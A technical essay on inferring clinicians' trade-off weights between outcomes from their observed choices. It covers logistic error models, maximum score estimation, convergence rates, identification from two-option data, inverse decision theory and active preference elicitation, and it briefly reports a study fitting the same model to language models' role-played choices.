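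The confidence interval leaves out this uncertainty. Wang and Wang's Assumption 5 requires the errors in the outcome regressions to shrink faster than 1/√n, so that they become negligible next to the error in w. Wang and Wang say that ordinary linear and generalised linear models typically meet this requirement. But when fitted to the same n patients, such models have errors that shrink only at the rate 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of patients halves both these errors and the error in w, so their relative size stays the same.

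The problem would not have shown up in the simulations. The ratio of the error from the outcome regressions to the error from the randomness of the doctors' choices is roughly β times the standard deviation of an individual outcome. This ratio is about 0.1 in the simulations with a constant weight and more than 10 in the radiation study. The simulated intervals were therefore about right, while the radiation interval is probably much too narrow. A wider interval might well include 0.60, but it would also be weaker evidence that the method works.

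van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show how to relax this kind of requirement in a logistic model of choices over time. They fit the preliminary models on separate data and add a correction term to the final estimate. The estimated log-probabilities of the choices then need to converge only faster than n^(−1/4), as long as certain products of errors shrink faster than 1/√n, so the analyst can use flexible machine-learning methods. In simulations with 10,000 decision histories, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated value of a fixed decision rule from 0.082 to 0.014, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 97% of 300 datasets.

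These results concern the value of decision rules, so they don't directly give a corrected interval for w. Van der Laan and colleagues also assume that the observer never sees the rewards. This means they can't separate choice precision from the scale of the rewards, so they set the precision to 1. Wang and Wang can estimate β because they measure the outcomes and require the weights to add up to 1.

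The formula also assumes a single β for all doctors and patients. Suppose two doctors both have w = 0.7, but one is careful (β = 4) and the other careless (β = 1). If both face the same mix of the single-outcome choices described earlier, pooling their records gives an estimate of 0.67, only slightly too low. If instead the careful doctor handles all the choices that differ in Z and the careless doctor all those that differ in Y, the coefficients are 0.7 for Y and 1.2 for Z, and the estimate falls to 0.37.

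Finally, two doses with the same score must have the same chance of being chosen. Wang and Wang think this results naturally from negotiation between doctor and patient, but doctors may prefer a familiar dose. Suppose that, out of habit, they pick the lower of two doses with the same score 73% of the time. The shares of 70% and 40% for types A and B then imply a w of 0.44 instead of 0.54, because habit explains some of the apparent caution. An analyst could add an intercept to the regression to represent the habit, but would need more than two types of patient to estimate it.

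### Later work

In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) added a term of this sort to the same regression. They told language models to answer as a patient, a physician or a member of the operations staff, and had them choose between ways of running an emergency department. Shorter waits required keeping a minor injuries unit open for longer. The extra term measured how much a model favoured whichever option came first.

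For the smaller of two models, Qwen3.5-9B, the order of the options affected choices far more than the outcomes did. On pairs that Boresta and colleagues had left out of the fit, the regression always predicted that the model would choose the first option, as did a regression with no information about the outcomes. In the patient role, the estimated weight on waiting time was 0.70, with an interval from 0 to 1.

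The small model was still better than random in an obvious sense. Across the three roles, Boresta and colleagues gave it 30 choices in which one option had both a shorter wait and shorter opening hours, and it picked that option 24 times. It made all six mistakes when the better option came second. An observer could be sure that the model beat chance and still learn almost nothing about its trade-off weight.

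The larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, made no mistakes on the same test. Its estimated weights were 0.75 as a patient, 0.72 as a physician and 0.64 as operations staff. For the physician role, however, outcome information did not clearly improve predictions on the left-out pairs, so a weight can look reasonable even when the regression explains little. Wang and Wang test whether β is zero but report no check on patients left out of the fit.

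Some researchers prefer to ask people about trade-offs. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) is pessimistic about learning a population's health preferences from its actual decisions, and recommends surveys with hypothetical choices instead. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, use the same kind of weighted score as the radiation study, which Lu Wang also co-wrote. But they estimate each patient's weight from a questionnaire, and let it change between stages of treatment. They assume that once the analyst knows a patient's characteristics and answers, the treatment gives no further information about that patient's preferences. The quality of the doctor's choices therefore doesn't affect the estimate, but their method also discards the information in those choices, which the 2024 method depends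 on.

*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing clinicians two sets of outcomes and asking which is better. An algorithm selects the comparisons that should reveal most about which treatment to prefer. In tests based on Parkinson's disease records with 13 outcomes, it led to better treatment decisions than existing ways of selecting the same number of comparisons. Because each question states the outcomes, errors in predicting a treatment's effects can't distort the meaning of an answer, though the analyst still has to predict those effects to recommend a treatment. Giordani and colleagues model clinicians' mistakes much as Wang and Wang do, making them rarer when the two sets of outcomes differ more in value and assuming the same level of noise for all clinicians.

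## Four meanings of "better than random" and what each identifies

"Better than random" can describe the total value of a doctor's choices, the share of all choices that are right, the share that are right for each kind of patient, or a logistic formula for errors. Being right more often than not with every kind of patient implies the first two, and the logistic formula with a positive β implies the other three. These assumptions range from revealing nothing about w to determining its exact value.

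### A higher total score than random choice

Suppose we assume only that doctors' choices give patients a higher average score than random choices would. Let G_Y and G_Z be the average gains over random choice on the two outcomes. The assumption then says that

w·G_Y + (1 − w)·G_Z > 0,

which rules out only the weights under which random choice would have done at least as well.

Wang and Wang compared the radiation doses that patients received with random doses. The toxicity rate was 15.4% under the observed doses and 17.7% under random ones, so G_Y is 0.023. The tumour regrowth rate was 20.9% under the observed doses and 35.6% under random ones, so G_Z is 0.147. Since both are positive, the doctors beat random choice for every w from 0 to 1, and the comparison rules out none of these weights.

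For any one patient, a higher dose improves tumour control but increases toxicity. Doctors can still beat random doses on both outcomes, for example by giving the highest doses to patients whose livers will receive little of the radiation. This skill doesn't show how much tumour control they would give up to spare a liver. The assumption can rule out weights only if doctors do worse than chance on one outcome. If toxicity had instead been two percentage points worse than under random doses, the assumption would have ruled out weights above 0.88.

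Luckett and colleagues' simulations don't rule out any weight either. Their formulas imply that doctors who are right 60% of the time, with a true weight of 0.25, beat a coin toss by about 0.14 on Y and 0.46 on Z.

With the doses that Wang and Wang's method recommends, toxicity is 15.2% and regrowth is 17.3%, both also lower than with the doctors' doses. As with the antidepressant rules, improving both outcomes is not evidence for the estimated weight.

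### Right more than half the time on average

Suppose that in 70% of cases both outcomes favour the same option, and the doctor gets 90% of these easy cases right. In the other 30% the outcomes conflict, and the doctor gets only 40% right. Overall accuracy is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%.

Now take a wrong weight that recommends the worse option in every conflict case. It matches 90% of the doctor's choices in the easy cases and 60% in the conflict cases, for a total of

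0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81%.

As in the antidepressant example, the weight that matches more choices is the wrong one. Assuming better-than-even accuracy doesn't identify the right weight either, because the easy cases alone guarantee that every weight matches at least 63% of choices. Better-than-even average accuracy doesn't even guarantee a higher total score than random choice, because the mistakes may occur in the cases with the most at stake.

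### Right more than half the time in every case

Let c(x) be the doctor's competence in cases of kind x, and compare the true weight with a wrong one. Where the two weights recommend the same option, they match the same choices. Where they differ, the true weight matches a share c(x) of the choices and the wrong weight matches 1 − c(x). The wrong weight therefore loses

c(x) − (1 − c(x)) = 2c(x) − 1

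in each of those cases. Its total loss is the average of 2c(x) − 1 over the cases where it errs, multiplied by the share of cases where it errs.

In the example, 2c(x) − 1 is −0.2 in the 30% of cases with a conflict, so the loss is −0.06. The wrong weight therefore matches 81% of the doctor's choices, while the true weight matches 75%. If the doctor were right in 60% of the conflict cases, the wrong weight would match six percentage points fewer than the true weight. When competence is above one half in every case, a wrong weight does worse than the true weight unless both make the same recommendations.

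The economist Charles Manski based an estimator on this idea in 1975. In Manski's model, applied to our problem, the doctor picks the first option if

w·ΔY + (1 − w)·ΔZ + ε > 0,

where ΔY and ΔZ are the contrasts, first option minus second, and ε is an error. As *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) explains, the key restriction is that ε has a median of zero in every kind of case. The error is then equally likely to push the doctor towards either option, so the better option usually wins. Otherwise the errors can follow any distribution, and the distribution can differ from one kind of case to another.

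Each candidate weight gains a point for every choice it matches and loses a point for every choice it doesn't. The maximum score estimate is the weight with the most points, and therefore the highest match rate. Mukherjee, Banerjee and Ritov (2019), in *Optimal Linear Discriminators For The Discrete Choice Model In Growing Dimensions*, describe this as a classification problem in which the analyst looks for the rule that disagrees with the fewest choices.

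When competence is constant, Luckett and colleagues' method differs only in that it selects the weight with the lowest match rate if that rate is further from 50% than the highest. This happened in their bipolar study, where the estimated weight of 0.039 on depression matched only 43.1% of the doctors' choices. If doctors are right more than half the time with every kind of patient, the published estimate is the worst-fitting weight.

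A doctor who picks the best of three doses 40% of the time is beating chance, so "more than half" is no longer the natural standard when there are more than two options. Mukherjee and colleagues use a condition called rank ordering, which requires that the doctor be more likely to choose a better option than a worse one. Wang and Wang's model satisfies this condition whenever β is positive.

As with types A and B, accuracy in every case may still leave a range of weights. Suppose the records contain only two kinds of choice. In the first, one option gains a unit of Y and loses a unit of Z, so the contrasts are (1, −1) and that option is better if w is above 1/2. In the second, one option gains a unit of Y and loses two units of Z, so the contrasts are (1, −2) and that option is better if w is above 2/3. If most doctors choose the gain in Y when it means losing one unit of Z but refuse it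 when it means losing two, w lies between 1/2 and 2/3.

More choices of the same two kinds won't narrow this range, but they will quickly make the observer sure of it. At a competence of 60%, the chance that most choices of one kind are wrong is about 2% with 100 choices and below 1 in 10,000 with 400. Blevins (2015) proves more generally that estimates of the range can converge arbitrarily fast when the contrasts take only discrete values.

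The observer can narrow the range to a single value only with choices whose break-even weights lie arbitrarily close to w. Manski's *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response. Asymptotic properties of the maximum score estimator* (1985) shows that the weights are not identified if the contrasts are bounded and no case comes near a tie. Even with suitable contrasts, a finite sample leaves small gaps between break-even weights, so many values of w earn the same score. *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019) notes that Manski defined the estimate as the whole set of these values.

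Maximum score can also miss information that the every-case assumption provides. If doctors split exactly evenly on the (1, −1) choices, neither option can be better, so w must be 1/2. But maximum score then gives weights on either side of 1/2 the same number of points from these choices. *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2023) finds that, with contrasts of this kind, maximum score doesn't always return the smallest range that the assumptions allow.

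### Errors that follow a formula

Suppose that 60% of doctors take the gain in Y when the contrasts are (1, −1) and 40% take it when they are (1, −2). Under the logistic formula, the log-odds of these shares are 0.405 and −0.405, so

β(2w − 1) = 0.405 and β(3w − 2) = −0.405.

The solution is w = 0.6 and β ≈ 2. As with types A and B, the formula narrows the range to a single number.

The exact shape of the logistic curve has little effect on the estimate here. Doctors make mistakes 40% of the time on both kinds of choice. If mistakes depend only on the gap in value and become rarer as the gap grows, the two gaps must be equal, which gives w = 0.6 for any such curve. If the shares were 80% and 40%, the logistic curve and a curve based on the normal distribution would both give w = 0.639. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*,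 likewise treat the error distribution behind the logistic model as an approximation to the normal, with slightly heavier tails.

The assumption that β is the same for both kinds of choice matters much more. Suppose doctors find it harder to judge a loss of two units of Z than a loss of one, so that β is half as large for the second kind of choice. The shares of 60% and 40% then imply a w of 0.57. If β is instead twice as large for the second kind, they imply 0.625. If the ratio between the two values of β can be anything, w can again be anywhere between 1/2 and 2/3.

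Luckett and colleagues' formula doesn't narrow the range in this example because it treats accuracy as independent of the gap in value, so the error rates can't be used to infer how far each choice is from a tie. A formula can narrow the range to a single point only if it links how often mistakes happen to how much value they lose.

### How fast the estimates improve

The assumptions also differ in how quickly more data reduces the error in w. Suppose first that the contrasts are known and vary continuously, and that accuracy falls smoothly to 50% as the options approach a tie.

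A candidate weight that is off by a small amount δ makes wrong recommendations only near ties, in a share of cases roughly proportional to δ. The doctors are close to guessing in those cases, so 2c(x) − 1 is also roughly proportional to δ, and the loss of agreement is roughly proportional to δ². Only about nδ of the n choices help to distinguish the candidate from the true weight, and chance shifts the difference in their match rates by about √(δ/n). The observer can detect the error only when δ² exceeds √(δ/n), so δ must be larger than about n^(−1/3).

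Kim and Pollard (1990) proved in *Cube Root Asymptotics* that maximum score estimates improve at this rate. The errors don't follow a normal distribution even in large samples, so the usual confidence intervals don't apply. Mukherjee and colleagues add that the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also fails here.

If the doctors instead choose correctly well over 50% of the time even when the options are nearly tied, a weight that is off by δ reduces agreement in proportion to δ, not δ². Equating δ with √(δ/n) then gives an error of about 1/n. Mukherjee and colleagues give the same rate for choice probabilities that jump at a tie.

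With the logistic formula, clear cases help too. The observer can use a 5% error rate at one gap and a 20% error rate at another to work out where the tie should be, even if no case comes near it. Every choice then contributes to the estimate, and the estimate's error falls as 1/√n, the usual rate in statistics.

| Assumption about errors, with the contrasts known | Error in w falls as | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
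|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls smoothly to 50% at a tie, in an unknown way | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much | 1,000 times as much |
| Choices follow the logistic formula | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| Accuracy stays well above 50% up to the tie | n^(−1) | 2 times as much | 10 times as much |

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on maximum score's cube-root rate without further assumptions. A faster rate is possible if choice probabilities vary smoothly with the contrasts. *Two-Stage Maximum Score Estimator* (2020) describes Joel Horowitz's version of maximum score, which replaces the all-or-nothing points with a smooth curve. This version's error falls as n^(−2/5), and can approach n^(−1/2) if the choice probabilities are smooth enough.

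Another option is to assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on the gap in value, without specifying how. Mukherjee and colleagues credit Roger Klein and Richard Spady with an estimator for this case. In large samples, its errors are normally distributed and as small as that assumption permits. An analyst can therefore get the faster rate without assuming a logistic curve, but still has to assume that equal gaps produce equal error rates.

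In Luckett and colleagues' Theorem 13, the error in the weight shrinks as 1/√n. We might expect 1/n, since they assume accuracy that doesn't fade at ties, but they have to estimate the contrasts. They assume that the errors in these estimates shrink as 1/√n, and these errors shift the apparent position of every tie by a similar amount. In the theorem, the large-sample error in the weight comes entirely from the outcome regressions, not from the randomness of the doctors' choices.

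It follows, as Luckett and colleagues mention in Remark 15, that if competence is the same for all patients, its level has no effect on the large-sample error in the weight. In their simulations it has a large effect: with 500 patients, the standard deviation was 0.08 at a competence of 0.6 and 0.01 at 0.8. The large-sample result is evidently a poor guide at these sample sizes. The standard deviation at a competence of 0.6 also halved between 200 and 500 patients, whereas under a 1/√n rule it would have fallen by only 37%. Both the effect of competence and this faster fall suggest that the doctors' randomness was still the main source of error.

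The theorem also requires that, for some share of the patients near a tie, competence stays a fixed distance from 50%. If doctors come close to guessing there, the theorem doesn't apply, and the argument above suggests that the error from their choices will fall only at the cube-root rate. Luckett and colleagues leave to future work how conditions near ties affect the rate of convergence.

### How much of the precision comes from the formula

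The answer depends on how varied the contrasts are. Suppose each choice offers a gain of 1 − v units of Y for a loss of v units of Z, with v spread evenly between 0 and 1. Taking the offer is right if w is above v. Let the true weight be 0.5 and let doctors follow the logistic formula with β = 10, which makes them right 86% of the time. Standard large-sample formulas then give these approximate standard errors for w:

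| Choices | Logistic model | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.013 |

An analyst using maximum score would need about 21,000 choices to match the precision of the logistic model with 1,000. The logistic model's advantage is smaller in small samples. With 80 choices and β = 28.8, as in the radiation study, the standard errors would be roughly 0.02 for the logistic model and 0.03 for maximum score.

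This design is ideal for maximum score, because some choices come close to every possible tie. With only the contrasts (1, −1) and (1, −2), maximum score could never narrow the weight further than the range from 1/2 to 2/3, and all further precision would come from the formula. The radiation study is probably between these extremes. Doses and the amount of radiation reaching the liver varied somewhat, but 80 patients can't supply many close decisions near every possible weight.

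Without any formula, the study shows only that the doctors beat random doses on both outcomes, which leaves w anywhere from 0 to 1. The published interval is much narrower, from 0.525 to 0.586. To narrow the range this much, Wang and Wang need both the variation in the data and the assumption that doctors' mistakes become rarer at the same rate for every patient and for both outcomes. The interval accounts for chance but not for the possibility that this assumption is false.

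### Testing whether decision-makers beat chance

Wang and Wang test whether β is zero and treat a significantly positive estimate as evidence that doctors do better than random. The test can reject pure randomness, but it can't show that the doctors are competent, because the analyst estimates the weight w from the same choices. For example, doctors who give everyone the lower dose out of habit would look both highly accurate and extremely cautious, because the lower dose is best for every patient when w = 1.

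To check directly whether a doctor was right, we usually need to know w. The exceptions are cases where both outcomes favour the same option, like those Boresta and colleagues used to test language models. But the doctor with 75% accuracy would pass that test, getting 90% of these easy cases right, and still mislead the observer about the weight. Competence matters most in the conflict cases, where we can't measure it without already knowing w.

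Asking people to make the same choice again can show how noisy their answers are, but not whether their usual answer is right. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people make the same risky choice 75–85% of the time when asked again. If errors on the two occasions are independent and equally common in every case, people give their more usual answer about 85–92% of the time.

The every-case assumption is at least falsifiable. Suppose most doctors refuse to give up one unit of Z for one more unit of Y, but agree to give up two units of Z for the same gain. The first choice is right only if w is below 1/2, and the second only if w is above 2/3. If the contrasts are correct and all the doctors share one weight, they can't be right more than half the time in both cases.

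Randomised trials offer another kind of check. Zach Shahn and Mats Stensrud, in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, compare the average score under usual care, V_U, with the averages if everyone received the treatment, V_T, or no one did, V_C. If doctors treat a share p of patients, a lottery that treated the same share would achieve p·V_T + (1 − p)·V_C. The difference,

G = V_U − [p·V_T + (1 − p)·V_C],

equals the covariance between receiving the treatment and benefiting from it. A positive G means that doctors are directing treatment towards patients who benefit more. A trial can supply V_T and V_C without the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, provided its patients represent those in usual care.

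In one of Shahn and Stensrud's examples, treating everyone raises the average score by 0.25 over treating no one, while usual care raises it by only 0.05. Even if no doctor does worse than treating no one, at most 20% of encounters can be with doctors who do at least as well as treating everyone. If the doctors treat 75% of patients, G is 0.05 − 0.75 × 0.25, or about −0.14, so a lottery that treated the same share of patients would do much better. Doctors can therefore meet the paper's "charitable" minimum standard and still do worse than random.

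However, G can be negative even when doctors are right more than half the time with every group of patients. Suppose half the patients would gain 0.1 from treatment and the other half 0.3, and doctors treat 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. Usual care then adds 0.135 to the average score, while a lottery that treats 75% of all patients would add 0.15. The logistic formula rules this pattern out, because under it patients with more to gain are more likely to receive treatment. A negative G, calculated with the true weight, would therefore be evidence against the formula but not against the weaker assumption that doctors are right more than half the time.

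The calculation also needs a score, which depends on a weight. If the trial reports both outcomes, an analyst can calculate G for each and combine them as w·G_Y + (1 − w)·G_Z. If both values were negative, the doctors would have done worse than a lottery under any weight. If both were positive, every weight would remain possible, as in the radiation study. With G_Y = 0.02 and G_Z = −0.01, the doctors beat the lottery only if w is above 1/3. An analyst can use trial averages to test whether doctors achieve a better total score than random choice, but not whether they choose correctly for each kind of patient.

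*Evaluating Treatment Protocols using Data Combination* (Bhattacharya, 2012) uses trial data to compare groups of patients. If doctors give a scarce treatment to those who will benefit most, the average net benefit in any treated group should be at least as large as in any untreated group, even when doctors know things about patients that researchers don't. In an American study of heart surgery, Bhattacharya found that smokers needed a higher expected survival than non-smokers to qualify for an operation, after controlling for age.

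That finding could mean that doctors misjudged the benefits for smokers, or that they cared about something besides survival. Bhattacharya says the method tests two assumptions together, that those who allocate treatment predict its results correctly and that they aim to maximise the chosen outcome. We can't tell from a failed test which assumption is wrong.

Competence is easier to measure when researchers fix the standard in advance. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When overriding, 90% of the judges underperformed the algorithm, and most did no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it. An observer who pooled the overrides to infer what the judges valued would be relying mostly on people who, by that standard, had not beaten chance.

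## Which choices the data must contain

A doctor could choose correctly every time and still reveal nothing about the weight, because what an observer can learn also depends on the options the doctor had.

Suppose a doctor picks exercise programmes for back pain, and a programme that relieves one more unit of pain (Y) always restores half a unit more mobility (Z). The same programme is then best for every weight w, so knowing that the doctor beats chance doesn't narrow down w. The doctor's mistakes don't identify w either, because the fixed ratio between the outcomes makes it impossible to separate w from β, as with the three radiation doses described earlier. Those doses traded one outcome against the other, so a doctor who beats chance would at least reveal on which side of a single break-even weight w lies.

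Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove a general version of this for error-free choices. If one option in every pair is better on every outcome, all possible weights predict the same choices, so no method can find the weights, however many comparisons it uses. The observer can still predict every further choice of this kind. Correct predictions are therefore weak evidence that the weights are right, unless the test includes pairs for which different weights predict different choices.

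### Two options always lie on a line

As mentioned earlier, Wang and Wang's Assumption 7 can't hold when every patient has only two options, because two points always lie on a line. The covariance matrix of the two expected outcomes shows why. If the doctor picks the first option with probability p, the variances are p(1 − p)·ΔY² and p(1 − p)·ΔZ², and the covariance is p(1 − p)·ΔY·ΔZ. The determinant of the matrix is then

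p²(1 − p)²·[ΔY²·ΔZ² − (ΔY·ΔZ)²] = 0.

The assumption requires the matrix to have full rank for at least some patients, and a matrix with a determinant of zero doesn't have full rank. This consequence follows directly from Wang and Wang's condition, but they don't point it out, and they present their model as suitable for categorical treatments as well as continuous doses.

Suppose the contrast is (1, −1), so the first option has one more unit of Y and one less unit of Z than the second, and doctors choose it 69% of the time. The log-odds are 0.8, which gives β(2w − 1) = 0.8. This equation holds for β = 2 and w = 0.7, for β = 8 and w = 0.55, and for β = 0.8 and w = 1. More choices of the same kind would make the 69% estimate more precise but would not show which of these pairs is correct.

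A second kind of patient, with contrast (1, −2), separates the three explanations:

| β | w | Share choosing the first option, contrast (1, −1) | Share choosing the first option, contrast (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 69% | 55% |
| 8 | 0.55 | 69% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 69% | 69% |

Each kind of patient gives one equation in the two unknowns βw and β(1 − w). Two contrasts in different proportions are enough to determine both, provided that all the patients share one weight and one β. This is also a deduction from the published model, since Wang and Wang's identifiability theorem doesn't cover the case. Their Assumption 9, which they add to calculate confidence intervals, is closer to the right condition. It requires full rank only after averaging a covariance matrix over patients, so two-option data can meet it even though no single patient's matrix has full rank.

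When patients share a weight, those who fail the full-rank condition can still provide information about it. Neither kind of patient in the table meets the condition, yet together they reveal w exactly. Wang and Wang's remark that such patients provide "no preference information" is too strong in this case.

This result depends on the two kinds of patient having the same weight. Shares of 69% and 55% fit β = 2 with a weight of 0.7 for everyone, but if the weights can differ, they also fit β = 8 with weights of 0.55 and 0.675. An analyst could rule out the second explanation by assuming a formula for how weights vary between patients, but the answer would then depend on the formula. It is safer to add a third option for the same patients, one that gains one unit of Z without losing any Y. Its log-odds against the status quo are β(1 − w), which supplies the missing equation without using data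 from other patients.

Contrasts that are almost proportional are also a problem, because small errors in the recorded shares can change the estimates a lot. Suppose the second kind of patient has contrast (1, −1.1), so that the true share is 67.7%. If chance makes the recorded share 65.5%, the estimate of w falls from 0.7 to 0.6. If the recorded share is 69.8%, the estimate of β is close to zero and the estimate of w is meaningless. With contrast (1, −2), errors of similar size would change the estimate of w by only about 0.02. This problem occurred in Wang and Wang's simulations, where the three datasets they removed for extreme estimates had a nearly singular matrix. The recommended doses in those datasets still scored reasonably well, so the scores alone would not have revealed the bad weights.

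### What mistakes add

Under the logistic model, mistakes can reveal the weight even when the choice involves no trade-off. How much they reveal depends on β.

If one option is better by 1.5 units of Y and 0.5 units of Z, it is the right choice for any weight w, and it leads by 0.5 + w. A faultless doctor always picks it, but a logistic doctor with β = 2 picks it 77% of the time if w is 0.1, 88% if w is 0.5 and 94% if w is 0.9.

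Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that however many reward functions are possible, there are two-option problems in which perfect choices carry no information about the reward function, while the logistic model's choice probabilities reveal it completely. The result assumes that the observer knows the exact probabilities, which would take unlimited data.

With limited data, the usual measure of what a choice reveals is the Fisher information. If β is known, the standard error of w after n choices is about 1/√(n × information). In this example each unit of w adds β to the log-odds, so the information per choice is β²p(1 − p), where p is the chance of picking the better option. For w = 0.5:

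| β | Chance of picking the better option | Information about w | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 240 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 350 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.02 | 4,700 |

The information peaks at a β of about 2.4, when the doctor is wrong about 8% of the time. A much less precise doctor chooses almost at random, and a much more precise one almost never makes the mistakes that would reveal the weight.

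Wang and Wang write that a larger β reduces the variance of the estimates. This is true in their simulations, where doctors choose a dose on a continuous scale, because a precise doctor's dose lies close to the best one, which depends on w. With two options, the effect of a larger β depends on whether the data include near ties. In the earlier example with break-even weights spread evenly from 0 to 1, the information per choice is roughly equal to β, so a larger β always reduces the variance. When every choice is clear, as in the table, raising β eventually increases the variance.

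To infer w from clear cases, the observer must also know β. If the observer in this example assumes a β of 2 when it is really 1.6, they will infer from an 88% share that w is 0.5 instead of 0.75. An even split indicates a tie whatever β is, so near ties are more trustworthy evidence.

Chan and colleagues simulated behaviour in 20 small random decision problems. Nearly every type of irrationality they tried made behaviour more informative than perfect choice at some intensity, as long as the learner knew the type and intensity. When the learner wrongly assumed logistic errors, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour.

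### Inverse decision theory

Uncertainty about the facts of a case can create near ties, even if the decision-maker never makes a random mistake. Laidlaw and Russell analyse this situation in their work on inverse decision theory, which uses someone's yes-or-no decisions to work out how they weigh two kinds of error.

Their running example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let w be the weight on avoiding unnecessary treatment and 1 − w the weight on avoiding a missed heart attack. If the patient has probability q of having a heart attack, treatment does worse on the first outcome by 1 − q and better on the second by q. It is the better choice when

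(1 − w)·q > w·(1 − q),

which simplifies to q > w. Each patient's break-even weight is therefore just the probability of a heart attack.

If tests always settled the diagnosis, q would be 0 or 1 for every patient. All competent doctors would then make the same decisions, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm could usefully estimate w from those decisions, however many it had. Estimating w therefore requires decisions about patients with intermediate values of q.

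Their first theorem covers a doctor who makes the best possible use of the information available. To estimate w to within ε, the observer needs to see a patient with q just above w whom the doctor treated and one with q just below w whom the doctor didn't. The theorem guarantees this accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ after

log(2/δ)/(p_c·ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common patients are near the break-even point. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate w to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If such patients are ten times rarer, the number rises to about 740. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

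Real doctors may overlook relevant information. In the second theorem, the doctor makes the best possible decisions with limited information, such as blood pressure and heart rate, and the observer knows those limits. The same formula applies, but the observer must calculate q from the information the doctor used.

Suppose a doctor with w = 0.3 ignores heart tracings (ECGs). Among patients who otherwise look alike, 80% have a normal tracing and a 5% risk of a heart attack, and 20% have an abnormal tracing and an 80% risk. Their average risk is 20%, which is below w, so the doctor treats none of them. An observer who calculates risk from the tracings will see the doctor refuse to treat patients with an 80% risk and wrongly conclude that w is above 0.8. An observer who knows the doctor ignores the tracings will correctly conclude only that w is above 0.2.

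This doctor is wrong about every patient with an abnormal tracing, which violates the assumption that the doctor is right more than half the time in every case. The observer can still recover the weight because they know why the doctor makes these mistakes.

The third theorem covers an observer who doesn't know which information the doctor ignored. The number of decisions needed grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. Laidlaw and Russell show that some problems require this many. The number needed also grows with the complexity of the rules the doctor might be using. If the doctor relies on only a few of the recorded characteristics, though, it grows only with the logarithm of the number recorded. The theorem also assumes a limit on how quickly the doctor's rule can diverge from rules based on other information as w changes.

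An observer can't always recover w just from knowing that a doctor's decisions are close to the best possible in total value. Laidlaw and Russell prove this with a case in which few patients have a q near one half. In this example, a doctor who decides as though w were 0.4 loses very little even if w is really 0.6, so the observer can't tell the two weights apart.

All three theorems assume that the observer knows the true risks and that the doctor never treats identical patients differently. The small sample sizes depend on both assumptions. If doctors guess when q is close to w, one decision on either side of the break-even point is no longer enough to show where that point lies.

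### Choosing the questions

An observer who relies on existing records has to wait for informative cases. Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023), in *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, let an algorithm choose them instead:

1. Start with a probability distribution that treats every w between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
2. Show the doctor a patient whose q is at the median of the distribution.
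3. If the doctor treats the patient, shift probability towards lower weights. If not, shift it towards higher ones.
4. Repeat with the new median.

If the doctor never errs, each answer halves the range. Four questions are enough to estimate w to within 0.05, and seven to within 0.005. If the doctor is right with the same probability every time, say 75%, the error still shrinks exponentially. After each answer, the algorithm multiplies the probability on the side the answer supports by 1.5 and on the other side by 0.5.

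The most informative questions are near ties, where people are least reliable. Robertson and colleagues therefore also give a version that repeats similar questions until one answer has a clear majority. If accuracy falls steadily to 50% at the tie, their theorem implies that the error falls at close to n^(−1/2), where n counts every repetition. This is far slower than halving, but faster than the cube-root rate for existing records without a formula for errors.

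Ge and colleagues reach a similar result for any number of outcomes. When answers contain no errors, the number of questions their method needs grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. When answers contain logistic errors, their bound implies that halving the estimation error takes about four times as many questions.

Robertson and colleagues tested their method on a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases. They ran no experiments with real people, and instead simulated decision-makers who looked at 15, 25 or all 30 of the recorded features. The average error in the decision threshold was between 0.046 and 0.061 when the algorithm chose 30 questions to ask, compared with between 0.157 and 0.195 when it learned from 30 decisions it hadn't chosen.

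In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 members of academic communities to compare possible results of a national system for allocating donor hearts. Each result was described by six outcomes, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. Participants could choose either result or answer that the two were too close to call.

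The algorithm first chose comparisons that would cut the remaining range of weights roughly in half, then switched to a slower procedure that is guaranteed to reach a given precision. It needed an average of 40 comparisons per person (range 17 to 74). In simulations with six outcomes, 250 random comparisons were not enough to reach the target precision.

Zilberstein and colleagues also compared their algorithm with Ge and colleagues' method. Both needed about the same number of questions when answers contained no errors, but when simulated people made mistakes on close comparisons, Zilberstein and colleagues' algorithm had 30% lower error. If a binary search assumes error-free answers, one wrong answer can make it discard the part of the range that contains the true weight.

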